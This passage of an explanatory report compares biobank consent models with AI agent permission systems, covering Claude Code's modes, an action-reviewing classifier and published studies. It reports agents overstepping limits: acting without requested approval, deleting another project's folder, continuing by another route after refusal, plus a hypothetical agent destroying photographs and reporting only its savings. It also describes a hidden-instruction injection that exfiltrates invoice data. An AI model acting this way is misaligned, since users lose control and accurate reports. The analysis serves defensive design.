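| Sent her address and phone number to a comparison website | Nothing certain, since the website may keep or share them |

Jenkins and colleagues give an example of the last kind. An agent trying to book a restaurant may give the user's address to one provider, fail to get a table and move on to another, while the first provider still has the address. They add that if the user revokes her permission halfway through, other agents working on the same task may continue as if it still applied. UK Biobank had the same trouble with data that researchers had already downloaded, but those copies went to institutions that had signed contracts.

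She can use any of these remedies only if she finds out in time, which is also a weakness of biobank withdrawal. An agent can report within minutes, faster than a newsletter, but this helps only if the report is complete. If the agent tells her that it has cancelled two unused subscriptions and saved her £14 a month, she has no reason to look further until her sister asks for the photographs.

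## Tiered and dynamic permissions for AI agents

The agent that sorted out the user's subscriptions cancelled the storage plan holding her sister's photographs without asking her. Developers have built several ways of making agents ask for permission, and most of them resemble a consent model that biobanks already use. As with those models, people stop reading the requests when they get too many.

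### How five products ask

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. One had no permissions for users to grant. The researchers gave the other four access to a test email account or a folder, assigned tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the permission and tried again.

| Agent | When it asked | What the user could control |
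|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | Before each action, if the user chose "Needs approval" for it | She could also choose "Always allow" or "Blocked", but "Needs approval" did not always produce a request |
| Claude Cowork (works on files on a computer) | Before it got access to a folder or deleted files | She could not withdraw access from an old session within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action that needed a permission | She could not approve anything in advance |
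| ChatGPT, agent mode (controls a remote browser) | Never | Nothing, and it opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) | Before actions, unless she switched on automatic review | She could switch the review off, but only for all tools at once |

Claude's "Needs approval" setting was misleading. With it selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and when Michael and Roesner asked why, it answered that their instruction had implied permission. They saw this at least three times and reported it to Claude's developer, Anthropic, on 2 July. A draft does little harm, but users who rely on the setting cannot tell which other actions Claude is taking without asking them.

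Claude Cowork's permissions lasted longer than its message suggested. A new session started without the old permissions, but reopening an earlier session restored them. A user could therefore leave a folder accessible for months after forgetting she had granted access, much as donors can forget that a biobank holds their samples.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems that researchers and independent developers had proposed. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed this only between sessions. Most of the others seem to treat permission as a one-time decision. The commercial products did better on this point, despite their faults.

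### The permission modes of Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The user picks a permission mode, which determines what it can do without asking her. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six:

| Mode | What runs without a request | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user, each time |
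| Accept edits | Reading, editing and simple file commands in the project folder | The user, each time |
| Plan | Reading, and usually commands that a second AI model has approved | The user, who approves a plan before any editing starts |
| Auto | Whatever the second model lets through | The second model |
| Don't ask | Actions on a list approved in advance | Nobody: the software refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Nobody |

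When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automatic option in March, Claude Code by default asked users to approve every file change and command. By November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default in the terminal and the VS Code editor, though users can choose another mode.

In auto mode, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order:

1. The user's own rules come first. She can write rules that block an action, allow it or require a request to her.
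2. Reading files and editing within the project folder generally go ahead.
3. The second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews nearly everything else. Among other things, it blocks actions that go beyond her request, send sensitive data elsewhere or irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

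The user can also approve a blocked action in conversation. She has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, and her approval covers one action unless she says it should continue to apply. A limit she sets, such as "wait until I review before deploying", stays in force until she lifts it. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a blocking rule. EnCoRe's researchers had a similar worry about paper consent forms.

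### One task under five designs

Suppose the user runs her subscriptions task five times, with one protection each time. The agent searches her mailbox for receipts, cancels the magazine, gives her address to a comparison website, signs the two-year phone contract and cancels the storage plan.

| Design | Nearest consent model | What she has set | Where the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of action | Tiered consent | Allows reading mail and cancelling subscriptions, but no new contracts and no sharing of her details | Before the comparison website and the phone contract |
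| Asking again when the plan changes | Dynamic consent | Approves a plan to cancel unused subscriptions | Before it starts, and again before the comparison website, because the plan did not mention her phone |
| Her own rules on when to ask | Meta-consent | "Cancel things without asking, ask before you spend money, never delete my files" | Before the phone contract, and before the storage plan if the software recognises that cancelling it deletes files |
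| An independent reviewer | A data access committee | Nothing beyond her instruction | Probably before the comparison website and the phone contract, and before the storage plan if the reviewer knows about the photographs |
| An expiring grant | Time-limited consent | Access for one hour | Nowhere, because the agent finishes in 15 minutes |

Like a tiered consent form, the categories fail because they leave out a distinction nobody anticipated. Cancelling the storage plan fits the box she ticked because there was no separate box for cancellations that destroy something. Her own rules do better only if the software classifies the cancellation correctly, just as meta-consent depends on somebody labelling a study commercial or public.

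The plan might save the photographs if it lists the storage subscription by name and she notices it. A plan that mentions only "three unused subscriptions" gives her no more information than her own instruction did. In Claude Code, approving a plan also switches the session to the mode she selects, and she has to return to plan mode herself to get another plan. Approving a plan is therefore closer to a single specific consent than to dynamic consent, unless a separate check detects when the agent departs from the plan.

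The reviewer is limited by what it can see. When Claude Code sends actions to the classifier, it includes the user's messages and the agent's actions but leaves out most of what the agent has read, so that a malicious web page cannot give the classifier instructions. A subscription reviewer built the same way would not see the storage company's warning that it deletes files after 30 days. UK Biobank's committee had a similar problem with plans that applicants did not disclose.

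The expiring grant protects her only afterwards, by stopping the agent from opening her mailbox again next month. This is useful because few people remember to withdraw access. For the photographs, the best arrangement would combine a plan that names each subscription, a rule that the agent must ask before destroying any data, and access that ends with the task. It would interrupt her two or three times.

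### Learning from earlier answers

Most research on these designs uses simulated tasks. An agent can ask for permission less often if it predicts how the user would answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share in invented situations, such as managing their health or money. They then built a model that predicted each person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of similar participants.

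The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. With no record of a person's earlier answers, its accuracy was 66.9%, and one to four earlier answers improved it by 10.8%. When it predicted only where it was confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, but it left the other decisions unmade. The participants may have been more generous or more careless than usual because their own data was not at risk. Wu and colleagues also found that people often allowed too much or too little, so the model partly learned to reproduce their mistakes.

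Even an accurate prediction of what a person would answer is not permission. The model bases it partly on other people's answers, so it has no more authority than a survey of donors. A prediction is a good reason to list the most likely option first in a request, but not a good reason to send someone's medical history without asking.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approvals may also come from tiredness or a deadline. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. A third of the 107 said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee had stopped caring because the requests all looked similar. If software treated these approvals as preferences, it would give the agent wider access because the user had stopped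 paying attention.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a more cautious program that learns only from limits the user has chosen. It describes every action by four features: where its input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data are, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. If the agent tries to search a sales file for prices, the user can allow searches of that file or of the whole sales folder. Later actions run without a request only if they stay within an approved limit on all four features, so a search of the user's entire home folder would prompt a new request. The user can also state absolute rules in ordinary words, and the program blocks any action that breaks them.

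Li and colleagues tested ConLeash in three ways:

- **Simulated records.** They replayed 984 sequences of actions that an AI model had written from descriptions of real tools. ConLeash let through 98.3% of the actions that should have run without a request and caught 99.4% of those that should not.
- **Recorded sessions.** They replayed 50 real sessions from six software developers, containing 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had approved. ConLeash caught 278. Claude Code's auto mode caught 6, and a standing "always allow" caught none.
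- **A user study.** Sixteen people did set tasks with ConLeash and with ordinary requests. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% without it, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash.

The real sessions are the most useful evidence, but Li and colleagues judged them by ConLeash's own definition of going too far. Auto mode checks for dangerous actions, and it let an agent working on one project delete a folder in another because it treated the deletion as an ordinary file operation. Anthropic has changed auto mode since then, and its current rules might block that deletion. The comparison still shows why a danger check would probably miss the storage plan. Cancelling a subscription is an ordinary act, and only this user's circumstances make it harmful.

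In the user study, ConLeash correctly applied 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote. It could not interpret "don't touch my photos", for example, and it cannot record time limits such as "allow for today". An AI model has to classify each action before the fixed rules apply. This takes nearly five seconds, and a classification error can cause a needless permission request or let a real problem go unnoticed.

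### Whether people read what they approve

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of practitioners said they were more willing to let an agent read than do other things, 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain wider powers, and 67.3% were less likely to allow an action that did not fit the task. But only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% approved them by default. The answers are self-reported, and the sample came largely from professional contacts and online communities.

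Anthropic's figures suggest that the accounts are flattering. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. This does not prove carelessness, since most requests concern harmless commands. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command:

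| | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's block rate did not fall. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the gap is too large for either to explain. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

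People pay more attention to some requests than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, against 3% of requests for a single action. Users reject some plans only to revise them, but a plan also gives them something they can judge against their aim, which a single command often does not. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the finished result.

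Rules that users write in advance are less reliable than meta-consent's supporters might hope. Salerno and colleagues summarise a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some wrote rules about which consequences to allow. The written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they had to decide when they were busiest, and they then approved most of the overreach.

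Answering requests takes an agent's user far more time than it takes a biobank donor. Ten requests a year would take a donor about 20 minutes, and many donors would not answer at all. Anthropic says that its permission requests require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day from developers. In a simulated study that Hossain and colleagues ran in 2026, people took a median of 16 seconds over a plain approval request and 33 seconds over one that explained the consequences, so a hundred requests would take between 27 and 55 minutes a day. Fatigue also affects donors and users differently. A tired donor loses nothing that day by ignoring a message, so she stays silent and the biobank loses her data. A tired user who ignores a request leaves her own task unfinished, so she clicks "allow" carelessly and loses the protection the request was meant to give her.

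### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A user who read each request carefully would still miss some violations. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from one supplier contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor and the email tool, and the file name looks right. If she says yes, the auditor gets the data she wanted to keep private.

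UK Biobank's platform had the same weakness, because it let people both analyze data and export results, and people apparently exported records disguised as results.

Hossain and colleagues propose an approval screen that they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It works like this:

1. The software records what the agent actually does, without relying on the agent's own account.
2. A new file inherits the history of every file that the agent read to make it. Report.csv therefore carries the history of the raw invoices, whatever its name.
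3. Before the agent sends anything, the software compares the combined effect with the user's original restriction. It classes the action as allowed, as a violation or, if the record has gaps, as unknown.
4. The screen quotes her restriction, names the file and recipient, and explains that the file came from raw invoice rows. She can open the evidence, and she decides whether the action breaks her rule.

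They tested the screen with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 invented requests, half of them harmful. Twenty people used each of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
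| The ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The full log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures the benefit of putting those facts together. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may have been no better than the log. When the violation passed through several steps, which is where people most needed help, they approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen. In ordinary use, harmful requests would make up far less than half of all requests, and people would probably become less watchful.

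The software that checked the agent's actions did better than the users. Hossain and colleagues ran two small AI models on simulated office tasks and had the software block every action it classed as a violation or as unknown. Out of 120 runs containing an attack, the number in which the agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The software recognised 86.2% of the violations that built up over several steps when it had a memory of earlier steps, and 20% without it.

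These results depend on a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, the blocking software let the agent finish only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. An agent that sorts out subscriptions works on other companies' websites, where no such record may exist. Blocking whatever the software cannot trace would be safe, but it might prevent the agent from cancelling most of her subscriptions.

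### What carries over from biobanks

A biobank's rule for interpreting silence is useful for agents too. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode denies any action the user has not approved in advance, just as RUDY's platform treats new options as refused. Auto mode passes the decision to a reviewer, as broad consent does. The mixed rule that suits biobanks would also suit agents. If the user says nothing, an existing permission would still cover acts that clearly fall within it, and all other acts would count as refused. Agents can be stricter than biobanks, because a biobank that refuses on behalf of silent donors can end up with skewed data, while an agent that waits only delays one person's task.

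The classifier that reviews an agent can also take account of what the user said that morning. An access committee cannot respect one donor's unwritten objection, because it compares each study with a form that half a million people signed. Like UK Biobank's Access Committee, though, the classifier is not fully independent, because Anthropic makes both the agent and its usual reviewer.

Biobanks are a less useful model for enforcement. A contract sets out what researchers may do with a downloaded file, while permission software can stop an agent before it acts. The software loses this advantage once the data leave the user's control.

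As under the Common Rule, a refusal does not always settle the matter with AI agents. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it continue by another route and could not tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit. Users often want an agent to find another route, for instance one that avoids opening a private file. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend letting users refuse either a single action or the whole approach. A user could then tell the agent not to read her password file, or not to attempt anything that requires her password.
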